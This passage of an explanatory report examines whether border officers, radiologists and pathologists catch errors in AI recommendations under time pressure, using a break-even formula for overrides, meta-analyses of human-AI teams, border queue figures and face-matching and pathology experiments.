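# Human checking of AI recommendations under time pressure in border control and medical diagnosis

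## What does it mean for a person to check an AI recommendation?

Border agencies and hospitals increasingly show staff a machine's answer before they have formed their own. At a passport desk, software compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph and shows the officer the word "match". The officer can let the traveller through or look more closely. In a breast-screening clinic, a radiologist opens a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, on which software has marked a small spot as a possible cancer. She can call the woman back for more tests or decide that the spot is harmless. Both the officer and the radiologist make the final decision while other people wait.

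In a "human in the loop" system, a person must approve the machine's output, or can reject it, before it takes effect. "Recommendation" here means any such output, including a face match result, a risk alert about a traveller, a marked spot on a scan or a suggested diagnosis. A scan returned with no marks also counts, since it implies that the radiologist can move on. Having a person check the output does not guarantee that they will catch the machine's errors rather than simply approve them. Researchers have run many controlled studies of this problem with medical images, fewer with faces, and very few at working border posts, so the evidence is stronger for hospitals than for borders.

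### Two directions of error

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong recommendation, from under-reliance, which is rejecting a correct one. A border officer over-relies when he admits an impostor because the screen showed "match", and a radiologist under-relies when she dismisses an AI's mark on a real cancer.

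Over-reliance can lead to a commission error, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation, as the officer did. It can also lead to an omission error, in which the person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, a doctor may miss a cancer in an unmarked corner of the image because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

Researchers often suspect that automation bias is behind both errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition, on which people use a machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they follow the output instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves. The term describes how someone reached a decision, whatever the psychological causes, and the decision may still be right. An officer who approves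 a hundred correct matches without looking at a face has shown automation bias every time but made no mistakes, so the habit only becomes visible when the machine is wrong.

Seeing a person accept a recommendation therefore tells an observer little about reliance. If the officer would have judged the two faces to be the same anyway, the word on the screen changed nothing, and an observer cannot know whether the officer relied on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability that the person goes with the machine's recommendation when it differs from the human's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) similarly compares people's decisions before and after the advice, and draws no inference where the first decision already agreed with it. Researchers can record that first decision in a laboratory, but a passport desk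 that shows "match" first leaves no earlier judgement to compare with.

### What a check needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the European Union's own institutions, sets a standard for what counts as a real check in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It defines "meaningful" oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system", as opposed to a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture. "Effective" oversight has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for instance because it prevents harm or makes decisions fairer and more reliable. The EDPS builds on the work of Sterz and colleagues, who treat the two words as synonyms because the definitions overlap so much. The EDPS offers no legal interpretation, so these definitions do not establish what the law requires.

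By these definitions, a conscientious officer who studies every face without improving the decisions has not provided meaningful oversight. A human signature could still have other uses, such as giving the traveller somebody to hold to account. Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, but they grant that someone else might start from accountability or human autonomy.

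They derive four conditions from their starting point: the person needs causal power over the system or its effects, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. At a passport desk or in a reading room, the first practical requirement is time, and how much depends on the judgement. The EDPS compares verifying that a picture shows a person driving with deciding whether the same picture shows an offence, and only the second calls for much thought. An old photograph can slow one-to-one face matching (deciding whether a face and a document photograph show the same person), which otherwise looks like a quick verification. The decision window, the time between seeing a case and having to decide it, may not get longer to allow for this.

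The person also needs evidence that does not come from the machine, such as the traveller's face, an earlier scan or the patient's history. More output from the same machine is a poor substitute, as Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced with advice from a language model. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement was no sign that the advice was right. Showing the separate verdicts still raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, and it cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. These changes appeared only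 where the separate verdicts agreed, which people took as corroboration.

It is awkward to require skill of the people who check a machine, because organisations often buy the machine for tasks it does better than those people. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed this out in 1983, in a paper that the EDPS quotes at length. A person can still help if they make mistakes on different cases from the machine, but a general reputation for expertise does not show that they do.

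A person checking an AI recommendation needs to be able to reject it in practice, as well as having the formal authority to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, and advisers could formally override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports heavy workloads, limited training and unclear rules about when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff had the formal power to stop a faulty notice, but management wanted a high volume of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

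### The break-even test

One can measure whether a check improves decisions using three rates. The machine's accuracy, *a*, is the share of its recommendations that are right. The person's catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the person corrects. The wrongful override rate, *h*, is the share of right recommendations that the person overturns.

A share *a* of cases starts out right, and the person leaves 1 − *h* of those alone. The remaining 1 − *a* start out wrong, and the person repairs a share *c* of them. Adding the two gives the accuracy of machine and person together:

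joint accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting the machine's own accuracy, *a*, leaves (1 − a)c − ah, the errors repaired minus the errors introduced. Checking raises accuracy only if that difference is positive, which means

c/h > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is right. For example, if the machine is right twelve times out of thirteen (*a* = 0.923), the person's catch rate must be more than 12 times the wrongful override rate. The table shows this for 1,000 cases, of which the machine gets 923 right and 77 wrong.

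| Person checking | c | h | Errors repaired | Errors introduced | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92.3% |
| Overrides one case in twenty at random | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4 | 46 | 88.1% |
| Catches 40%, overturns 5% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 31 | 46 | 90.8% |
| Catches 40%, overturns 2% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 31 | 18 | 93.5% |
| Catches everything, overturns 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 77 | 92 | 90.8% |

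The person in the third row is skilled, with a catch rate eight times their wrongful override rate, so an override from them is good evidence that the recommendation is wrong. But the machine is right so often that this evidence is not strong enough, and the pair does worse than the machine alone. If the person cut their wrongful overrides from 5% to 2%, the pair would do better than the machine, even without catching more errors. The last row is the least intuitive, because it shows that someone who catches every error still does net harm if they overturn one right recommendation in ten.

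An auditor might find the same test easier to use in another form. Accuracy rises only if more than half of the person's overrides are correct. About 40% are correct in the third row and about 62% in the fourth. This standard is harder to meet when the machine is more accurate. At 99% accuracy the required ratio is 99, so a checker who raised accuracy with a mediocre machine may lower it with a better one.

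In the used-car experiment, the machine was right 75% of the time, so overriding it would improve accuracy only if participants' catch rate was more than 3 times their wrongful override rate. Mishra and colleagues report that participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. This gives a catch rate of about 39% and a wrongful override rate of about 28%, a ratio of 1.4. Joint accuracy was about 64%, some 11 points lower than if participants had accepted all the advice. The participants were lay people with some experience of used cars, and the result does not carry over to trained officers or doctors, but it does show that willingness to disagree with a machine does not by itself improve accuracy.

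Both *c* and *h* have to be known, but organisations tend to record neither. They can easily record how often staff follow the machine, but good and poor checking can produce the same rate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a machine that is right in 66.7% of cases and people who follow it in 66.7% of cases. If they override only wrong recommendations, joint accuracy is 100%. If they override only right ones, it is 33.3%. The EDPS cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed the recommendation 95% of the time. It takes this as a reason to question whether the officers were using their own judgement. The concern is reasonable, but officers who checked perfectly would also follow the system 95% of the time if it were wrong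 in one case out of twenty.

An organisation also cannot assume that giving people more time will only help them resist wrong advice. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) describes an experiment in which longer deliberation was associated with more successful resistance to wrong AI advice, but also with more rejection of right advice. Time may not be the cause, since hard cases may simply take longer. If it is, extra seconds would raise both the rate of resisting wrong advice (*c*) and the rate of rejecting right advice (*h*), and whether they helped would depend on which rose faster.

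### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but at a border or in a hospital some errors are worse than others. Delaying an honest traveller for a few minutes is less serious than admitting an impostor. The EDPS suggests training operators to know which kind of error to watch for, and gives a missed breast cancer as an example of a potentially life-threatening error. Suppose that a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm.

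Consider only the reassuring recommendations, "match" or an unmarked scan, and let *q* be the share of them that are right. A correct override now catches an impostor and saves *k*. A mistaken one delays an honest traveller and costs 1. Checking lowers the total cost if k(1 − q)c is greater than qh, or

c/h > q / (k(1 − q))

The required ratio has fallen by a factor of *k*, so with *q* at twelve in thirteen and *k* at 10, it drops from 12 to 1.2. The person from the third row, who made the pair less accurate, is now well worth having. For every 1,000 reassuring recommendations, they catch 31 impostors, which is worth 308 delays, and cause 46 delays.

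The weighting is reversed for alarms. Overriding a false "no match" avoids one delay, but overriding a true one lets an impostor in, so the required ratio is multiplied by *k* and becomes 120. On these numbers, the officer should feel free to question a "match" but be very reluctant to override a "no match".

These numbers assume that both kinds of recommendation are right equally often. At a border they will not be, because of prevalence, the share of cases in which the thing looked for is present. Imagine 100,000 travellers of whom 100 are impostors, and a machine that passes 10 of the impostors and stops 2% of everyone else. Its "match" is right 97,902 times and wrong 10 times, so the required ratio for questioning it is 979, even after division by *k* = 10. Its "no match" is right 90 times and wrong 1,998 times, so the required ratio is only 0.45, which reverses the earlier advice. An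 officer who catches 40% of the machine's errors and overturns 5% of its correct recommendations would now be justified in second-guessing matches only if admitting one impostor were as bad as about 1,200 needless delays. Some people would say that it is. The value of *k* is a judgement that cannot be calculated from these figures, and an organisation that installs a human check without discussing *k* still makes that judgement implicitly.

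### How often the pair beats the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, provides the broadest evidence on whether real human-AI pairs pass this test. It is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of earlier experiments. Following a plan they registered in advance, the researchers looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people and the machine each did alone and how well they did together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

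They expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. The pairs did clearly better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07). Where law or custom rules out letting the machine decide by itself, the comparison with unaided people is the practical one, and it supports using the machine. It doesn't show that the person's checking helps, because a machine can greatly improve on a weak human performance even when the person makes the result slightly worse than the machine's alone.

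The supplement to the paper makes it possible to count how often pairs succeed, which cannot be read from an average. Among 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair beat the better partner in 140 (44.4%). Adding a person to the machine raised accuracy above that of the machine alone, the baseline of the break-even test, in 165 (52.4%). These raw counts do not take study size or statistical significance into account.

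How well the pair did depended heavily on whether the person or the machine was better alone. The pair beat both when people alone outperformed the machine (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the machine when the machine alone was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and a machine with 73% accuracy on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair 69%. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair 90%. Since *a* was 0.73 in both tasks, the required ratio was 2.7 in both, and participants exceeded it when classifying birds but not when judging reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at sensing when to trust themselves over the machine. If so, human checking works best when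 people are already better than the machine, and an agency that buys a face matcher because it beats its officers should expect the officers' overrides to reduce accuracy.

Performance also depended on the type of task. In decision tasks, where people choose among set options or give a number, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). Passport control and image-based diagnosis are decision tasks. In tasks where people create something, the gain over the better of the two was not statistically distinguishable from zero (*g* = 0.19). Explanations from the AI, displays of its confidence, and the type of participant made no significant difference.

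It is uncertain how far this applies to clinics and border posts. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input, which matches the arrangement considered here. But results varied enormously between experiments, with 97.7% of the variation due to something other than sampling error, and the tasks researchers chose may not resemble working practice. Most experiments also used a single overall score. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology a less accurate human-AI pair might be preferable if the person prevented rare and very serious errors. This is the case where *k* is large, and it still requires a person who catches those errors.

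In a newer synthesis by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Human-AI pairs again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35). The two syntheses share few studies, so their agreement is more informative than if the second had only updated the first. However, AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the team audited only 30 papers at each stage. In an exploratory analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, unlike in 2024. The comparison with the better partner uses only 171 of the effect sizes, because most of the experiments did not report how the AI performed alone.

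## How much time and information does the person checking have?

The number of a machine's errors that a person can catch depends partly on how much time and information they have. Published times for border control range from a few seconds to several hours because some cover only the comparison of a face with a photograph, some the whole transaction at the desk, and some the wait in the queue.

### Seconds at the desk, hours in the queue

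The shortest official figure is 12 seconds, the average time an officer at an EU airport booth has to decide whether someone has the right to enter. It comes from *Frontex at a Glance*, a brochure published by the EU's border agency in about 2015. Frontex gives no method alongside the figure, so it is best treated as an official estimate. In that time, the officer must check that a traveller from outside the EU has a valid passport, a visa if required, a good reason for the visit and enough money to pay for it. The officer also has to rule out an alert in the Schengen Information System, a shared database that includes criminal suspects, missing people and people barred from entry. EU citizens get a lighter check, so an average across all travellers would hide how long the harder cases take.

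Comparing the faces could take half of the time a border officer has. In several experiments without a time limit, people took 5 to 6 seconds on average to decide whether two faces matched, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a study of how people use face recognition software. Those participants didn't also have to inspect a passport or deal with a queue.

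The same study cites a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control, which earlier researchers had reported. This is a goal rather than a measurement, and it covers all the processing of a passenger, which could include scanning the passport, waiting for a database to respond and asking a question or two as well as judging the face. It therefore need not contradict the 12 seconds. The *Smart Borders Pilot Project Technical Report Annexes* (2015), from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, gives clearer start and end points than either of these figures. Timing starts when the traveller crosses the yellow line in front of the booth and ends when they leave the control post.

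The newest figures concern the Entry/Exit System, which the EU began introducing in October 2025 and which became fully operational on 10 April 2026. For non-EU nationals on short stays, it replaces the passport stamp with a digital record that includes a face scan and fingerprints. *Queues of over 3 hours and missed flights* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026) reports the European Commission's claim that the average check takes no more than 70 seconds, and the view of Airports Council International, which represents airport operators, that a check can take up to 5 minutes. Both could be true, since one is an average and the other a maximum. The first registration takes longest, and in the first months nearly everyone was registering for the first time. At least some of the extra time is spent collecting fingerprints and a face scan, so a longer check doesn't necessarily give the officer more time to consider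 whether the traveller is who they claim to be.

Within days of the EES entering full operation, passengers were reporting queues of three to four hours. On 12 April, more than 100 people missed a flight from Milan Linate to Manchester because of the queue for passport control. A Commission spokesperson replied that the system was working very well and that only a few countries had technical problems. Biometric Update's *Frontex warns EES border queues could persist for another two years* reports that in June a Frontex official predicted it would take one or two years for things to settle down. Travellers are supposed to register only once every three years, but many border posts were collecting fingerprints and face scans at every entry. Many of the gloomier figures are reports of bad days, not systematic measurements, and come from airports and airlines, which want the rules relaxed.

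When a border agency sets a queue target and a staffing level, it also sets the average time for each check, whether or not anyone has asked how long a proper check takes. Britain has had a target of getting 95% of European travellers through within 25 minutes of joining the queue, and Australia has aimed for 92% of passengers within 30 minutes. If 180 passengers reached passport control together, four booths would have to average 35 seconds per passenger to get 171 of them (95%) through in 25 minutes. With eight booths, the average could be 70 seconds. If four booths took 5 minutes per passenger, the last person would get through after 3 hours and 45 minutes.

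### A check at a staffed booth

The officer first inspects the passport, and a scanner reads its printed data and chip. The officer then compares the traveller's face with the printed photograph or the digital image from the chip, as *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) describes. If face recognition software is in use, its result also appears on the officer's screen.

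The document itself may be false, and no officer can remember the security features of every passport in the world. INTERPOL (2022), the international police organisation, offers a database called FIELDS to help. The officer scans the document, the software identifies the model, and a "Quick Check Card" shows what the genuine security features look like so that the officer can compare them with the document. This recommendation is unusually helpful because it gives the officer something to check against and leaves the decision to them. But comparing the two takes time, and INTERPOL observes that officers at this stage have only seconds to judge a document.

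The first officer often chooses between admitting a traveller now and, if in doubt, sending them to a second-line check, where a colleague can spend longer on them. This check usually takes place away from the queue. Officers there examine the document more closely, compare the faces again and interview the traveller before they decide, according to *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022).

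The old passport stamp carried a number identifying the officer responsible for approving the entry, but it did not show how carefully the officer had checked.

### A check at an e-gate

An e-gate is a barrier that opens when software has approved the traveller. According to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024), the software must confirm that the document is genuine, that the traveller's face or fingerprints match the data on the document's chip, and that the traveller has permission to cross.

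An officer called the operator supervises the gates from a control station. Frontex's *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015) gives the most detailed account of the job and rules out gates without an operator. The operator watches a screen, responds to alerts and decides how to handle exceptions, and is also supposed to watch the queue for suspicious behaviour. A second officer on the floor helps travellers, conducts short interviews and takes people to second-line checks.

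In field tests, one officer could typically supervise three to ten gates. Frontex advises a maximum of seven on arrivals and ten on departures. The average at the time was five, with three in France and the Netherlands, seven in Portugal and up to ten in Finland. These numbers are more than ten years old, and better software may have changed them.

If each traveller spends 20 seconds in a gate and all the gates are busy, someone passes through every 4 seconds with five gates and every 2 seconds with ten. Both intervals are shorter than the 5 to 6 seconds that people take to check a face when nobody is hurrying them, and the operator has other things to watch. At these speeds, the operator can supervise the gates but cannot compare every face with its photograph. Five busy gates would leave the operator 6 seconds per face only if each traveller spent 30 seconds inside.

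The job is also tiring. Frontex recommends that operators watch for no more than 30 minutes at a time when travellers arrive continuously, after which they can swap with the officer on the floor. On the assumptions above, about 450 people would pass through five gates in that half hour. One country gives its operators fewer gates at peak hours and more when traffic is light, which helps preserve the time available for each traveller.

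When the software fails to match a face, the operator decides what happens next. Some systems let the operator accept the traveller anyway. Otherwise the traveller goes to an officer for a manual identity check, and to the second line if necessary. A database alert or an unreadable chip also leads to a second-line check. Many failed matches have innocent causes, such as strong light behind the traveller or a traveller looking the wrong way.

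After a "match", the gate opens without any such handover, and nobody compares the faces unless the operator happens to notice something. People therefore spend most of their effort on the machine's rejections, and nothing prompts them to check an impostor it wrongly accepts. In the earlier example of 100,000 travellers, an officer who deals with the machine's rejections would meet about 22 honest travellers for every impostor, and would never meet the 10 impostors it let through.

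### Reading rooms and emergency departments

Medicine has no equivalent of the 12-second figure, because the time a reading takes depends so much on the type of image. A screening mammogram usually consists of four pictures, while a CT scan can have hundreds of slices. Radiologists have no fixed time limit for each reading, but they work through a list, and a longer list leaves less time for each one.

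In a made-up example, a radiologist has eight hours for 80 X-rays and 20 CT scans, an average of 4.8 minutes per examination. If phone calls and questions from colleagues take up an hour, the average falls to 4.2 minutes. Spending one minute on each X-ray would then leave 17 minutes for each CT scan, and spending two would leave 13. The average is therefore a poor guide to how carefully the radiologist read any particular image. An interruption in the middle of a scan may also do more harm than the lost time alone would.

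AI recommendations also take time to check. If looking at the software's marks added 30 seconds to each examination, a radiologist who reads 100 examinations a day would need another 50 minutes. The radiologist could make up that time by reading some images faster with the software's help, but would then be relying on the software for those images.

In an emergency such as a stroke, a doctor may have to decide whether to give a clot-dissolving drug that helps only if given within hours of the first symptoms, and the patient loses brain tissue while the doctor decides. Asking a colleague for a second opinion would be sensible with a doubtful mammogram, but during a stroke the delay can harm the patient.

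### What more time cannot supply

Even with unlimited time, an officer or doctor can still be limited by seeing a result without the evidence behind it. Face recognition software calculates how similar two images are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. eu-LISA explains that staff can adjust this threshold to make the system stricter or more lenient. An officer who sees only the word "match" cannot tell whether the score was far above the threshold or barely over it. If a manager lowers the threshold to reduce false rejections, the officer will see the same word for weaker evidence.

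Agencies sometimes deliberately show operators less information to save time. Frontex calls the amount of data on the operator's screen the key factor in how many gates one officer can supervise, and suggests moving less important details into pop-ups. It adds that the information officers need for border control should stay available. This advice is reasonable for an operator who would otherwise have too much data to read, but an operator with four seconds per traveller will not open many pop-ups, so the details moved there may in practice go unread.

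The person checking may also lack case history, which extra time with the same material cannot supply. A radiologist with last year's mammogram can see whether a spot marked by the software is new, but looking at the current image for longer will not show this. An emergency doctor may have an unconscious patient and no record of earlier illnesses. At the border, the interview that could explain an odd travel history mostly happens at the second line, after the first officer has decided whether to be suspicious.

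People also need to find out whether their past decisions were right, but officers and doctors can learn about their false alarms much more easily than about their misses. If an officer stops an honest traveller, the second-line check will probably clear the traveller within the hour, and someone can tell the officer. If the officer admits an impostor, the officer will hardly ever find out. Similarly, further tests soon show that a woman called back after screening has no cancer, while a missed cancer may come to light years later at another hospital. This imbalance could teach officers and doctors to intervene less even when they already intervene too little.

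Better records would help, but keeping them can intrude on travellers' privacy. Frontex accepts that checking the quality of e-gates may require temporarily storing travellers' face images, but says that agencies should keep such storage very limited. That limit makes it harder to establish later which matches were wrong.

### Deadlines and queues

The stroke doctor faces a hard deadline because the treatment stops working after a certain point, but border officers rarely face one. The 12 seconds is an average, so an officer who needs a minute can take it or send the traveller to the second line. The queue, the target and perhaps a supervisor who watches both discourage officers from doing so. Frontex says that making travel easier is the main objective to maximise for e-gates, and that security is a condition the system has to meet.

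Laboratory studies of face matching often impose fixed time limits. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites one in which accuracy fell when people had to answer within 2 seconds instead of 8 or 10. A border officer under pressure from a queue can hurry every traveller equally, or spend longer on the one who worries them and less on the others. An experiment with a fixed limit on every pair of faces cannot capture that choice.

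A long queue may leave officers with less information rather than less time. To prevent long waits, the European Commission allowed the 29 countries that use the Entry/Exit System to suspend parts of it during the summer of 2026. Biometric Update reports that Croatia's interior ministry described a limit of six hours at a time, in extraordinary circumstances. Officers would still scan the passport and record the entry, but they would not collect fingerprints or a face scan.

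## Does time pressure make people accept wrong AI recommendations?

People in a hurry often follow a machine's advice more, but it is less certain that they also accept more of its mistakes. Few experiments have varied both the time people have and the advice they get. Most tested volunteers who solved puzzles, compared strangers' faces or looked for weapons in X-rays of luggage, and one tested practising pathologists. None of the experiments below took place at a working border post or during a hospital shift.

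### How automation bias arises

The study of automation bias began in aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka examined how pilots used automated cockpit aids, and the definition of automation bias quoted earlier goes back to their work. A pilot has to fly the aircraft, talk to controllers and monitor the automation at the same time. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias and complacency, the failure to monitor a machine closely enough, both depend on how people divide their attention. When other tasks compete for that attention, people neglect a machine that seems to be working well. A border officer who has to scan a passport, ask about the purpose of a visit and watch the queue is in a similar position.

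Competing tasks cannot fully explain automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bias also appears when people have only one task, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to verify.

People may also gather less evidence before they decide. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured this by having 45 novices search X-rays of bags for guns and knives through a small window that they moved with a mouse, which recorded how much of each image they uncovered. On bags without a weapon, people uncovered less of the image when they had 5 seconds rather than 10, and when an automated aid had already shown its result. Stopping early does no harm if the bag is safe, but it leads to an omission error if the aid has missed a weapon in the part left covered.

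Anchoring is a subtler influence. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that the first number people see pulls their later estimates towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. They proposed that people start from this anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Adjusting takes effort, so people with less time should adjust less. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to AI advice, with the AI's answer as the anchor, and draws on a model in which people rationally stop early, giving up some accuracy to save time. But someone who makes up their mind before seeing the advice may anchor on their own first judgement instead, and time pressure should then make them follow the AI less.

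Trust also builds over a long run of correct outputs. Rieger and colleagues kept false alarms out of the first ten images in each block so that participants could come to trust the aid. But a few dozen trials can hardly reproduce the trust an officer might develop over months of working with a machine that is nearly always right, so laboratory studies may underestimate the effect of trust.

Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed the medical evidence in 2012 and proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician had the right answer but gave it up for the machine's wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues report that the studies in that review found rates of 6% to 11%. They also cite a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera for the estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, clinicians who would have made 20 mistakes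 in 100 cases would make about 25. Goddard's group suspected that workload, inexperience, trust and screen design contribute, but later work has not settled when each matters.

### Faces shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds

Alysha Hua, Peter Hancock and Daniel Carragher tested the effect of time directly in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Their 129 participants were members of the American public, most of whom had probably never compared faces for a living. Each judged 78 pairs of photographs, half of which showed the same person twice. A third of the pairs stayed on the screen for 2 seconds, a third for 5 and a third for 10. After the photographs disappeared, participants answered "same" or "different" and said how sure they were. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and gave a final answer. Neither answer had a time limit.

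The researchers truthfully told all participants that the system would be right 92.3% of the time. It made six mistakes, with one false "same" and one false "different" in each of the three time conditions. The researchers placed these mistakes on pairs that real software had scored close to the borderline.

The table gives the results. For each viewing time, Hua and colleagues report the final accuracy and the average of first and final accuracy, from which readers can calculate the first.

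| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Gain | Trials on which people changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points | 14.8% |

The advice helped at every viewing time, and significantly more at 2 seconds than at 10. People also changed their answers more often at 2 seconds. The researchers took this as a sign that time pressure increases reliance, but they suggested it happened because hurried people made more mistakes in their first answers and so disagreed more often with a system that was usually right.

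A little algebra shows how much of the effect this reason can explain. Let *a* again be the machine's accuracy, *p* the accuracy of people's first answers and *r* the share of disagreements in which the person gives way. When only two answers are possible, one side must be right in every disagreement. The cases where only the machine is right exceed the cases where only the person is right by *a* − *p*. If people give way equally often in both kinds of case, then

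final accuracy = p + r(a − p)

When participants saw the faces for 2 seconds, the gain was 14.8 points out of a possible 29.5. This makes their reliance level *r*, the share of disagreements in which they sided with the machine, 0.50. It was 0.51 at 5 seconds and 0.49 at 10. So time pressure made participants need the advice more often, but barely changed how often they accepted it when they disagreed with it.

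Wrong advice reduced accuracy at every viewing time. In 138 of the 774 trials with a system error, participants dropped a correct first answer for the system's wrong one. They switched on 33% of the error trials where they had been guessing, but on under 7% of those where they had felt certain. Hua and colleagues had predicted that people would accept more errors at shorter viewing times, but they found no significant difference in how far accuracy fell. The raw pattern leans towards their prediction, with accuracy falling by 44% of its initial level at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds.

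The machine made only two errors per condition, so each person could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on catching them, and the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. This problem is hard to avoid with a realistic machine, because the more accurate the machine is, the fewer errors there are to study.

The experiment provides firmer evidence that these people did not improve on the system. Their final answers were right on 78.9% of trials and wrong on 21.1%. The system was wrong on 7.7%, so on at least 13.4% of trials they answered wrongly despite correct advice. Their wrongful override rate was therefore at least 14.5%. At that rate, they could not have passed the break-even test even if they had caught all six errors.

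The experiment is a limited guide to border control because the faces had disappeared by the time the advice appeared. Participants who disagreed with the system could not look again, as an officer with the traveller still present can. An earlier preregistered experiment with easier faces had produced results in the predicted direction, but they were not statistically significant despite a large sample. Hua and colleagues, who reported that result openly, suspect that participants did too well without help for the advice to add much. Switching to harder faces was reasonable, but the evidence would be stronger if both experiments had shown the effect.

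### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people with relevant expertise. Of these, 25 were pathologists, and more than half of the whole group had over 15 years' experience. Participants looked at an image of tissue and estimated what percentage of its cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before some genetic tests because a sample with too little tumour DNA can produce a falsely reassuring result.

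Each participant judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI estimate on screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

AI help reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count cases of automation bias, the researchers treated an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. One common type of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 cases, participants switched from their original side of that threshold to agree with the AI. Of these switches, 29 corrected a wrong estimate and 38 made a right estimate wrong. So although the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average,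 switches towards it at this threshold introduced slightly more errors than they corrected.

Rosbach and colleagues calculated the study's headline rate of 7% by dividing the 38 harmful cases by all 560 assisted estimates. Many of those estimates could not have shown automation bias, either because the AI was right or because the pathologist was already wrong, so the 7% doesn't measure how often experts resist bad advice. That requires a rate based only on cases in which the pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. If there were 140 such cases, to use a hypothetical figure, the pathologists would have given in to the wrong advice 27% of the time.

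The 7% also excludes cases where the AI's mistake agrees with one the pathologist has already made, because the pathologist's judgement doesn't change. A correct recommendation could have warned the pathologist of the error. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2025), a companion study to *Stuck on Suggestions*, examines these cases and treats them as a form of confirmation bias.

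These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. The resulting errors seemed larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they did not test this difference statistically. With only 19 cases in each condition, the spread of the errors implies a standard error of about 6 points for a difference of about 8, so chance could easily account for it.

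#### Measuring how far people move

Because the pathologists gave percentages, the researchers could also measure how far each estimate moved towards the AI's. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

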